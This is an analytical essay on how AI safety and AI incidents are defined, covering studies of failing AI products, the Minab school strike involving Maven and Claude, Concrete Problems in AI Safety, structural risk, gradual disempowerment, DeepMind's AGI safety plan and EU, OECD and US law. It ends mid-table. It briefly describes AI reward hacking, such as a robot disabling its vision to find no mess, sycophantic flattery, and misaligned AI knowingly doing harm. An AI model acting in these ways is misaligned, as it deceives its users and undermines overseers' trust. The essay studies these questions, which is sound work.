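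They give two practical reasons for asking first whether a product works. A product that doesn't work has few benefits to weigh against its harms. It is also often easier to prove that a product doesn't do what the seller promised than to prove that it is unjust. Under American consumer protection law, for example, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a misleading claim without showing that the company meant to deceive anyone.

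To show how AI products fail, they started with more than 800 cases in another public repository and selected 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which a failure of the technology had reportedly done harm. Because they kept only failures, these cases can't show how common failure is. They sorted the cases into four groups:

- Tasks that no system could perform, such as identifying criminals by their faces.
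- Engineering failures, including badly chosen specifications, bad data and missing safety features.
- Failures that appear only after deployment, when conditions change or people use the system in unexpected ways.
- False or exaggerated claims about what the product can do.

Their idea of failure covers much more than departures from the specification. They considered defining functionality as fitness for the intended use, as living up to the seller's claims, or as meeting people's expectations, and found each definition inadequate. Some intended uses are impossible, a seller can choose a specification that doesn't solve the problem, and people's expectations bring in nearly every ethical question about AI. They classified kinds of failure without settling on a definition. Many of the failures on their list would count as working as designed under the written specification, so they disagree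 with the wide definition less than their paper's title suggests.

Hoffmann classifies some incidents differently from Raji and colleagues, which shows how much a label can depend on the researcher. The testing company ETS used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to take their English test for a British visa. It marked 97% of its UK tests as suspicious and declared 58% of the 58,459 tests invalid, and the government began cancelling visas. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%, which would mean about 340 to 10,000 false accusations among the roughly 34,000 invalid results. Hoffmann treats the case as a failure of human oversight, because two members of staff had to confirm each invalid result and they went along with an absurd rate of accusations. Raji and colleagues call it a design failure, because ETS and the government had put catching cheats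 ahead of protecting honest people. Hoffmann also cites the Uber crash in Tempe under human oversight, while Raji and colleagues blame missing safety features.

In 2022 they called it extremely premature to worry about losing control of an AI system, partly because the industry could not yet get AI to carry out any clearly stated objective. That is no longer a good reason to dismiss the worry, because leading models can now complete long and complicated tasks from a short description. Their argument about faulty products still holds. At least eleven incidents in Hoffmann's database are wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition, and a campaign that discussed only cameras that correctly identify protesters would ignore the people arrested.

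A case in Arkansas shows why plain failure needs attention. The state used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive, and many lost hours although their health hadn't changed. The algorithm handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy wrongly, and its calculations were incorrect for more than 19% of the people in the programme. Despite continual complaints, neither the state agency nor the supplier found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. Someone who assumed that the software worked might have debated whether the state should ration care by algorithm and overlooked the errors.

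### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), based largely on interviews with unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. It reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that 156 civilians died, 120 of them children.

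The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. An American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

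Military staff fed this record into the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data, and commanders use it to choose targets and coordinate strikes. Its recommended targets for the first day included the site. In earlier conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare target lists, but with Maven they did much of the work in minutes. The government had demanded an overwhelming assault, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

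Maven also used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Albergotti writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) that Claude scanned and summarised documents. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) gives Claude a larger role, ranking targets by importance and drafting legal justifications for strikes. Neither account establishes what, if anything, Claude did with the school's record.

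#### Who or what was to blame

Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that human analysts were to blame. They said the compound had probably been on a target list that the military had built up over decades, and that nobody had noticed the new walls or added the school to the database. Albergotti thinks an AI system probably would not have made this mistake, since even an internet search could have found the school. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that the AI was not the main problem, although he had no inside knowledge of the strike.

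The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times six months later also blamed outdated intelligence, but they added that some staff had relied too much on Maven. These staff expected the software to flag old or inconsistent information, though it is not clear why. The officials also pointed to cuts in the teams that try to prevent civilian deaths. The Pentagon had cut these teams by about 90%, and the one at Central Command, which carried out the strike, had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from the teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the mistake.

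These explanations are compatible, because an analyst can leave a record out of date and a planner can then trust software to catch the error. The later account is better sourced, because its officials took part in the investigation, but they are anonymous and the Pentagon has not published the evidence.

Palantir denied that it was responsible for the data Maven relied on or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. It also said that no evidence showed its software to be at fault. After the strike, the company added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to rule the target out. A person familiar with the work said the function has already caught some anomalies.

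Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that he did not know what part Claude had played in the Minab school strike, because the company can't see exactly how the military uses its models. He said that the use had not broken Anthropic's policies and that "a human makes the final decision", as Manson and Chang report in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, also says that humans kept the final authority. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, notes that nothing in the published reporting shows an AI system deciding by itself to attack the school.

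Human approval is weak protection if the person approving a target sees only the old record and has little time to question it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon project behind Maven, worries that officers will use the time AI saves them to make more decisions instead of better ones.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission said that the United States had not taken every feasible step to confirm that it was attacking a military target, and that this lapse "went beyond negligence". The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The finding is not binding. Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's own findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but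 the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

#### Trying the six mechanisms

Hoffmann published her study before the strike, and her categories don't fit the strike neatly. Nobody has produced evidence that Maven malfunctioned, and former officials told O'Connor that AI systems in the war had largely done what their makers programmed them to do. The contract, as Palantir describes it, didn't require Maven to detect that a record was old. But Maven fell short of what some of its users expected, much as the bedside camera did for the nurses. The missing check would probably count as a functional insufficiency under the car standards.

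Of Hoffmann's six mechanisms, failure of human oversight comes closest to the officials' account of these deaths. Integration harm also seems to fit, since the military put working software into a process with stale records, too little time and hardly any civilian-protection staff. But Hoffmann limits that category to systems that are not meant to be harmful, and she names targeting software as an obvious example of harm by design. Harm by design fits no better, because there is no public evidence that anyone built or used Maven to kill schoolchildren. Hoffmann notes that systems designed for harm can fail and do unintended or excessive harm, but that assumes that the system failed.

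Maven may also have made little difference. If the military had planned the strike on paper from the same database, it might have hit the same building. Under the wide definition, a death in a war fought with AI is an AI safety matter only if the system contributed to the harm in some way. Maven could have done so by encouraging misplaced trust or by speeding up the work. Faster work can lead to more mistaken strikes even if the software introduces no new errors. Suppose one target record in 1,000 wrongly lists a civilian site as military. An army that strikes 100 targets will probably hit none of these sites, but one that strikes 13,000, as US forces had by early April, can expect to hit 13.

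### What "safe" can mean when harm is the purpose

Engineers define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, so even a weapon can be called safe, odd as that sounds. The hard part is deciding who judges which risks are acceptable. Habli wants the people exposed to a risk to have a say, but an army won't consult the enemy soldiers it targets.

International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, sets a standard that neither the army nor its supplier can write for itself. It permits attacks on enemy combatants, but attackers must take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians. Human Rights Watch said in *Middle East conflict attacks on civilians and harms to children must end* (2026) that the United States appeared not to have taken them in Minab. By this standard, a targeting system is safe to the extent that it helps its operators attack only lawful targets, keeps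 harm to civilians within legal limits and stays under human control. It can fail this test without malfunctioning. The check that Palantir added after the strike suggests that at least one further precaution was technically possible, though outsiders don't know whether it would have caught this error.

A nudify app can't pass a test like this, because it has no legitimate target. Making it more accurate or easier to control would not make it safer for the people in the pictures.

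It would be strange to exclude weapons from AI safety, because an out-of-date record would then be a safety problem if it sent an ambulance to the wrong address but not if it led to a missile strike. Some people will object that the word "safe" makes weapons sound respectable, and that war should be left to the laws of war. They have a point, since a targeting system that meets this standard can still serve an unjust war.

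Military buyers could help address this in their requirements. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent such harm in AI tools, "so they don't get them". A supplier can then deliver what the contract describes without providing any check for schools. Lewis also thinks that whether anyone examines the results of a decision matters more than whether a human or a machine made it, because without that review an army can't tell if its tools are making things better or worse.

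## Research agendas: from accidents to harms with no failing part

Hoffmann could sort harms because they had already happened. Researchers who want to prevent harm have to choose in advance what to work on. In one of the lists they cite most often, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described five technical problems that they thought were ready for experiments. Much of the public debate at the time was about superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei and his colleagues thought this led to speculation without much precision, so they wrote about a robot that cleans an office.

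### Accidents and a cleaning robot

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an *accident* as a case where a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system built for that task does something harmful and unexpected. The paper sorts accidents by where in the design process things went wrong.

| Problem | Where it comes from | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective ignores most of the surroundings | Knock over a vase because that is quicker |
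| Reward hacking | The objective has an easy solution that defeats its purpose | Switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Checking what people really want costs too much to do often | Throw away a phone as if it were a sweet wrapper |
| Safe exploration | The system learns by trying things | Push a wet mop into an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | The setting differs from the one used in training | Clean a factory floor as if it were an office |

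A robot can break a vase without malfunctioning. If its designer rewards it only for moving a box across the room, and the vase is in the way, knocking the vase over is the best way to do the job. Amodei and colleagues still call this an accident, because they compare the result with what the designer intended, not with the objective the designer wrote down. Their definition therefore covers a lot of harm from systems that do exactly what their training rewarded. It would include GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI didn't want.

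The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but a robot can ruin many things in an office and nobody can list them all. A robot penalized for any change at all would try to stop people from changing things too. The designer could compare the robot's effects with what would have happened if it had stood still, but standing still can be dangerous when the robot is holding a heavy box. Amodei and his co-authors admitted that avoiding side effects was a stand-in for avoiding harm to others. "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it," they wrote. The designer still has to decide whose preferences count.

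The definition leaves out harm that the designer wanted, harm that the designer expected and accepted, and harm by users and attackers. Amodei and colleagues listed privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related topics, and said they strongly supported work on them. They would presumably have classed COMPAS's unequal errors as a fairness problem, and a criminal's use of an image generator as abuse. This was a reasonable way to limit the scope of one paper. But they also noted that people often called the reduction of accident risk "AI safety", and put that name in their title, so readers could easily mistake the five problems for the whole field.

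In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues added monitoring and "systemic safety" to the list. Systemic safety concerns dangers in a system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks that AI makes worse. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes their idea of safety as the wider one.

### Three of the problems in real life

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five problems with what had happened to real products. They agreed that the vocabulary described many of the technical difficulties but thought it missed many of the reasons the products did harm.

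Raji and Dobbe chose cars as their example of safe exploration. Uber and Tesla both improved their software with data from public roads, so pedestrians and other drivers shared the risks of the experiment. Engineers who study safe exploration try to stop a learning system from doing something disastrous, but Raji and Dobbe paid more attention to the people who were supposed to step in. In a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot could not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky, and neither its collision warning nor its automatic brakes came on. The driver could override the system at any time, a property AI researchers call *safe interruptibility*, but this did not prevent the crash because he did nothing. The NTSB blamed overreliance on automation, among other causes, and found that monitoring the driver's hands on the steering wheel was a poor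 way to keep him engaged.

Raji and Dobbe's other car case is the Tempe crash. They give Uber's inadequate safety culture as the official cause, but the NTSB listed the company's decisions only as contributing factors. The software also failed to recognise what was in front of the car in both crashes, so both would count as accidents under the 2016 definition. Raji and Dobbe add an explanation of why the backup didn't work.

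Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects is a better argument against relying on the designer's intentions. Netflix released subscribers' viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations, and a class action, *Doe v. Netflix*, accused the company of exposing private information. Netflix got the better recommendations it wanted, but its subscribers lost privacy. American law protects video records unusually well, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that the company would have been so willing to compromise without that protection. They note that screen addiction, which carries less legal risk, has had little influence on companies' decisions.

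They also count harm that happens before a system makes its first decision. Developers may need millions of photographs of people's faces to build a face-recognition model, and poorly paid workers label the training data, some of it graphic. No test of the finished model's behaviour would reveal these harms. They are harder to call AI safety problems, even under a wide definition. Habli's definition, for example, covers harm "caused by the use of AI", whereas these harms come from making it.

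Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable oversight is the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which spent $62 million over five years on a cancer treatment adviser based on IBM's Watson. Privacy law kept Watson from using patients' records, so it relied on official guidelines and journal articles. They argue that this made its advice too general and too slow to change. In 2018 regulators approved a cancer drug on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors' guidelines for lung cancer changed, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. However, the hospital had already ended the project by 2017, so the drug can't explain why it ended. No doctor had trusted the tool enough to use it on patients, so this looks like a functional insufficiency that people caught before it could harm anyone.

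Raji and Dobbe conclude that developers should not set safety requirements alone, and that the people a system affects need a real chance to object. If researchers judge a system only by what its designer intended, they never have to examine the designer's goals. Dobbe's response to the International AI Safety Report, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), returns to the subject.

### Railways, nuclear weapons and structural risk

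Even in the Netflix case, a company could have behaved differently. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Zwetsloot and Dafoe considered harm that might happen whoever was in charge. By then, people usually divided AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, where a person uses it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought both labels drew attention to the last step before the harm, and so to remedies such as better engineering, ethical guidelines and punishment, even though the causes often begin much earlier.

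Their first example is the European railway system before the First World War. Armies moved by train, and because the schedules interlocked, governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent account, this helped turn a crisis into a huge war, even though many of the decisions were defensive and made in uncertainty. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but if the account is right, the trains worked properly and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that technologies can have far-reaching bad effects even when they "behave just as intended".

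The nuclear example is similar. Nuclear deterrence depends on *second-strike capability*, a country's ability to hit back after an attack. Countries protect that ability by hiding some missiles, for instance in submarines. AI might analyse sensor data well enough to find them. A country that feared losing its weapons in a first strike would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. Its rival would know this and might feel the same pressure. Any resulting war might not involve AI at all, but AI would have made it more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not claim to know how plausible this was.

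They call this way of looking at risk a *structural perspective*, and people now call the dangers it reveals structural risk. To apply it, one can imagine replacing a single person involved. A more careful engineer might have prevented an accident, and a user with better motives would not have misused the system. If the danger would stay about the same whichever one person were replaced, its causes are structural. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

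Structural pressures can also contribute to an ordinary accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite reports that Uber's engineers felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of closing the self-driving unit. They wrote this months before the NTSB's final report, but the pressure could still help explain why engineers accepted dangerous trade-offs.

This makes it hard to say how much AI risk is structural. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an online guide to the idea, describes "structural" as a perspective, not a fixed category. Incentives play some part in almost any accident or misuse, so it makes little sense to ask what proportion of the risk is structural. The guide suggests asking instead how important incentives are for a particular danger, or how much changing them would help.

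The nuclear case also tests the limits of the wide definition. AI made the harm more likely, but the harm itself would come from warheads that may contain no AI. If AI safety includes such a war, it may also include anything AI does to prices, elections or diplomacy. One could limit the definition to cases where somebody can trace how a particular use of AI raised the danger. The missile-hunting software might meet that condition, though people would probably argue at length about whether it does.

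Zwetsloot and Dafoe were more concerned with who should work on these problems. They wanted engineers to work with social scientists and historians, who study how bad outcomes happen without anyone wanting them. They also wanted more work on international agreements, since a country that holds back alone may fall behind. They cited the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as precedents.

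### Is a known side effect an accident?

The words "accident" and "misuse" also imply a judgement about blame, which David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, thinks is usually wrong. His post *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) is about existential risk, or x-risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He thinks "misuse" is a poor description of how AI might destroy the world, because hardly anybody wants to destroy it. But he expects people to release AI systems recklessly, accepting some risk to everyone for a large gain to themselves. He wrote in the discussion under the post that "a known side-effect is not an accident", and he thinks calling the result an accident makes it sound unpredictable and excuses people who should have known better.

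Some writers do use "accident" as he fears. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines accidents as unintentional failures that happen even though developers mean well and follow reasonable safety practices. Under this definition, harm caused by a company that meant well but skipped those practices would be neither an accident nor misuse.

Several researchers replied that people often get blamed for what we ordinarily call accidents. John Wentworth associated the word with painfully obvious risks that nobody had dealt with, as in industrial accidents. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was more likely to excuse people, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation did anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point but worried that people who hear "accident" will conclude that developers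 only need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful.

Steven Byrnes wanted to keep some version of the distinction between accident and misuse. He said that when he warns that AI could kill everyone, people new to the subject tend to imagine a villain who wants that to happen, so he needs a word for the case where nobody does. But he agreed that the two categories don't cover everything. In one example, two countries each tell an AI to win a war, and the fighting kills everyone. The AIs have done nothing their designers ruled out, and the countries aren't necessarily bad actors. Krueger answered that it would be odd to say the designers intended this outcome, and suggested thinking of intentions as "incomplete specifications".

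The replies seem right about the word. Leveson's definition of an accident, an unplanned and unacceptable loss, doesn't imply that the loss was unforeseeable or that nobody is to blame. But Krueger's main complaint was about using the two words as if they covered every case, and there nobody gave him much of an argument. A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* borrows a finer scale from law. It can be applied to the hospital camera that ignored patients who got up slowly:

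- **Intent:** the company wanted patients to fall.
- **Oblique intent:** the company knew the camera would miss these patients and sold it anyway.
- **Recklessness:** the company knew there was a chance of this.
- **Negligence:** the company didn't know, but should have.
- **Accident:** nobody could have expected the company to know.

A court needs the scale to decide what the company deserves, but the man breaks his hip in every case.

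### Losing influence while every system does its job

Two years later Krueger helped to write the most detailed account so far of a disaster that fits neither word. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any AI system rebelling and without any sudden jump in what AI can do. The argument has six steps:

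1. Economies, states and cultures influence nearly everything that happens to people, and at present they mostly produce results that people can live with.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. But these systems also serve people because they need people's work and thinking.
3. As AI takes over that work, the systems need people less, and both sources of influence weaken.
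4. Some of these systems already reward things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, for instance when companies use their wealth to change laws.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, and may struggle even to survive.

The second step matters most and is easiest to see in the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and pay for work has stayed at around 60% of output for over a century. Someone can buy coffee because she has money, and she has money mostly because somebody needs her work. If AI does the work, that money goes elsewhere by default, and growers have less reason to produce coffee for her.

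Competition makes it hard for companies to keep people in charge of decisions. Suppose companies making up nine-tenths of an industry require people to approve every important decision and grow by 5% a year, while the rest let AI decide and grow by 20%. In the seventeenth year, the companies that let AI decide become the larger part of the industry. This can happen without any company wanting it, and even if the companies that kept people in charge made no mistakes.

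States also depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments that live on oil revenue already tend to listen less to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar from a government that lives on taxes from AI companies. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse an order, or stand aside while others overthrow the government, but automated forces might do neither. In culture, an idea that ruins the people who hold it has tended to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it whatever happened to its human followers.

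Kulveit and his co-authors think that the obvious remedy of taxing AI to pay everyone an income could protect people's living standards but weaken their position, since they would rely on a state that no longer depended on them. They make a similar point about using the state to protect culture, since a government that can decide which messages are acceptable can also use that power against its critics.

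None of this requires a malfunction. One AI system might buy supplies cheaply, another draft a law as a minister requested, and another write songs that people enjoy. Kulveit and colleagues write that the drift can happen while each system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals". Testing each system against its instructions would therefore reveal no fault. They propose other measures, such as AI's share of national output, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of legislation.

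#### Would everyone lose, or only most people?

The strongest objection is that people would still own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages may disappear but points out that the income would then go to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax it heavily. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If their AI systems were honest and obedient, the systems would warn them before they lost control, and they would have every reason to prevent it. The likely result is extreme power for a few people rather than a loss of power by everyone. Its rough guess is that a future in which the technical problem of alignment is solved but everyone loses power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. A slow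 process would also give people time to notice and respond.

One reply is that formal power can outlast real power. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but he doesn't set the rates or decide how to spend the money. A future president or company owner could end up in a similar position, approving whatever the institution's AI systems had prepared. The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because English kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war over his powers and was executed, which suggests that today's rulers might also fight to keep theirs.

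Another reply to the objection is that the owners might stop wanting to keep control. Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture shapes people's preferences as well as reflecting them. Owners who had spent years listening to AI advisers and watching AI-made films might come to think that handing over control was wise.

The disagreement also depends on what "aligned" means. If it means doing what the developer or owner wants, AI can be aligned while most people lose their influence. If it means serving the interests of humanity, a world where people have lost their influence against their will contains misaligned AI more or less by definition. The objection is much less of a problem for the wide definition than for the prediction of total disempowerment, since even in the critic's version, most people lose their influence because AI systems obey their owners.

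Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that he thinks such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out conflict, collective action and organised resistance. People react to what they believe is coming, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. He therefore expects that fear of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology itself does. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth. But his criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and his co-authors, who discuss resistance and explain why they think it might fail. AI surveillance could let a government stop protests before they grew, and countries that limited AI could lose ground to those that didn't. They support this with arguments and historical comparisons rather than measurements, and nobody can yet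 say which side has judged the size of these forces correctly.

### What Google DeepMind chose to work on

It is hard to tell how much a definition of safety influences research. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed the field's published work and argued against treating AI safety as only about existential risk. They found a great deal of research on practical problems with current systems, including how to make models resist deliberately misleading inputs and how to understand what happens inside them. This research varies mostly in how severe the harm is. A model fooled by a doctored picture is still making an error, so a field can study many everyday dangers and still pay little attention to harm from systems that work as designed.

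*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind means to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The lead author, Rohin Shah, is the same researcher who replied to Krueger, and the co-authors include Allan Dafoe, who helped to introduce the structural perspective. The paper divides the risks into four areas and concentrates on two.

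| Area | What happens | In the plan? | Reason or approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the AI to do harm, against the developer's intent | Yes | Test for dangerous abilities, restrict access, monitor users |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly does harm, against the developer's intent | Yes | Improve training and oversight, and treat the AI like an employee nobody fully trusts |
| Mistakes | The AI doesn't know that its outputs will do harm the developer didn't intend | No | Ordinary safety engineering should make severe harm much less likely |
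| Structural risks | People, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it | No | Each risk may need its own solution, often one that a developer can't provide |

Shah and colleagues chose these areas because each needs a different kind of remedy. In misuse and misalignment, an opponent (the user or the AI itself) may look for ways around a safeguard. Mistakes involve no opponent, so testing, gradual release and automatic checks on the AI's actions should work about as well as they do for human error. In their example of a mistake, an AI running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.

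The reason for leaving out mistakes depends heavily on how severe a harm must be for the plan to cover it. Shah and his co-authors limit the plan to incidents that would significantly harm humanity because society can't wait for the worst harms to happen and then learn from them, though they acknowledge that less severe risks also matter. They concede that the high threshold is part of the reason human mistakes rarely meet it. The Tempe crash and the Arkansas care cuts would fall far below it.

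DeepMind's reason for leaving out structural risks has more to do with who can address them. A developer can retrain a model, but it can't easily create the new norms or institutions that might calm an arms race. DeepMind expects its technical work to help indirectly, since a regulator can only require models to meet a standard if engineers know how to make them meet it. This division of labour is sensible as long as somebody else works on the norms and institutions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions is not enough to stop gradual disempowerment, and that nobody has a plausible concrete plan for stopping it. If they are right, gradual disempowerment would remain a danger even if DeepMind's plan fully succeeded.

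The plan also covers some behaviour that a narrower definition of failure would exclude. Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" very broadly, so an AI with a learned, instinctive bias can count as misaligned even if it never plans to deceive anyone. Sycophancy could qualify, though most of its harm is much too mild for a plan about severe harm.

Three of the four areas are defined by harm that the developer didn't intend, and the fourth by harm that no single party could have prevented by changing its behaviour. None of them covers a developer that deliberately builds a harmful system. Shah and his co-authors say their areas are not exhaustive. A company writing a plan for its own engineers has little reason to include harm it means to cause, so somebody outside the company has to deal with that harm.

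## How laws define the incidents and risks they cover

Lawmakers have to define incidents and risks in words that an official or a judge can apply. This section compares four texts: a definition from an international organisation, the European Union's AI Act, and two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All four cover more than malfunctions, but they differ widely in how much harm from working systems they include, mostly because their drafters chose to cover different kinds and severities of harm.

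### The OECD counts use as well as malfunction

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, based its definition on more than 18 months of discussion among experts, according to its article *Name it to tame it*. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) counts as an AI incident any event, circumstance or series of events in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads to harm, directly or indirectly. The harm can be:

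- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- a violation of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The definition lists "use" separately from "malfunction", so it covers harm from systems that work correctly. It has no condition about intention, so it covers both nudify apps and the camera that correctly identifies a protester, if the police then violate the protester's rights. It also lists "development", which adds people whom developers harm while building a system, such as the data labellers Raji and Dobbe describe.

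The OECD's definition sets no minimum severity. It could be this broad because it doesn't oblige anyone to do anything. It guides the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and a planned common framework for reporting. If companies had been required to report every harm it lists, they would probably have asked for a shorter list.

### "Incident or malfunctioning" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates duties, including one to report serious incidents. Under *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, a *serious incident* is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results: a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Of the four, only the breach of rights lacks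 the word "serious", so on the Act's wording even a small breach could count.

The duty to report falls on providers of *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes AI in some regulated products and in sensitive uses such as policing, hiring and the courts. A provider must tell the authorities as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or reasonably likely did, and no later than 15 days after learning of it.

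The Act does not define "incident" separately. The word presumably covers harm from systems that work as designed, since the drafters would have had no reason to include both "incident" and "malfunctioning" if they meant the same thing. A provider could still argue that an incident "of an AI system" has to involve a fault inside the system. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) aims to follow the OECD framework "wherever possible", which supports the wider reading. The Commission planned for a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*.

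Some critics think the draft still concentrates on failures. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that it assumes one system going wrong on one occasion. They describe pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to each other until prices rose, without anyone arranging it, even though each algorithm may have done its own job well. They want the guidance to recognise harm that arises from interactions between systems or builds up over many occurrences.

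The Act's wording is part of the problem. It refers to "an AI system" and to an incident, while the OECD definition refers to "one or more" systems and also allows a series of events. But better wording about causes might not make the Act cover the fuel prices. Paying too much for petrol isn't a death, a broken power grid or damage to property, so it would count only if someone could show a breach of fundamental-rights law.

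Malfunction also matters when the EU decides which products its rules cover. AI in a product can be high-risk if it is a "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, redefined this as a component whose purpose is to prevent danger, or whose failure or malfunctioning would endanger people or property. On a literal reading, this excludes software that sets the pace of a packing machine if its failure would only stop the machine. The software would be excluded even if workers hurt their hands when it ran the machine as fast as the factory asked. It might still count as high-risk if regulators treated it as a tool for managing workers, which the Act lists separately.

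### Systems the EU bans even if they work

Article 5 of the Act bans some uses of AI whether or not the system is faulty. The original list includes manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, exploiting weaknesses such as age or disability, social scoring, predicting crime from someone's personality or profile alone, and inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons. With some exceptions, it also includes live face recognition by police in public places. A classroom emotion detector would therefore be illegal even if it were always right, and so would most live police use of the protest camera.

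The amendments of July 2026 added two more bans, on AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026. A company breaks the law by selling such a system in either of two situations:

1. Making the material is the system's intended purpose.
2. The system foreseeably and repeatably produces it without significant technical modification, and the company has not put reasonable safeguards in place.

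The first describes a nudify app. The second describes a general image generator with weak protections, and regulators judging those protections must consider foreseeable misuse. This is a sensible answer to Hoffmann's difficulty in telling harm by design from misuse. A regulator still has to identify the tool, but no longer has to prove that its maker wanted the harm. The ban on *using* such systems is narrower. It applies only to people who use them in order to make the material, so it doesn't cover someone who produces an image by accident.

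The AI Act, including its bans, does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the 2026 amendments did not change that exemption. Maven, the targeting software behind the Minab strike, would therefore be outside the Act if a European army used it only for war. The exemption would not cover a police force that used the same software to choose whom to arrest. It depends on the system's purpose, regardless of how dangerous the system is or whether it failed.

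### What applies in December 2026

The EU has postponed much of the Act because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. New York also gave developers more time.

| Rule | Start date |
|---|---|
| EU: original bans | 2 February 2025 |
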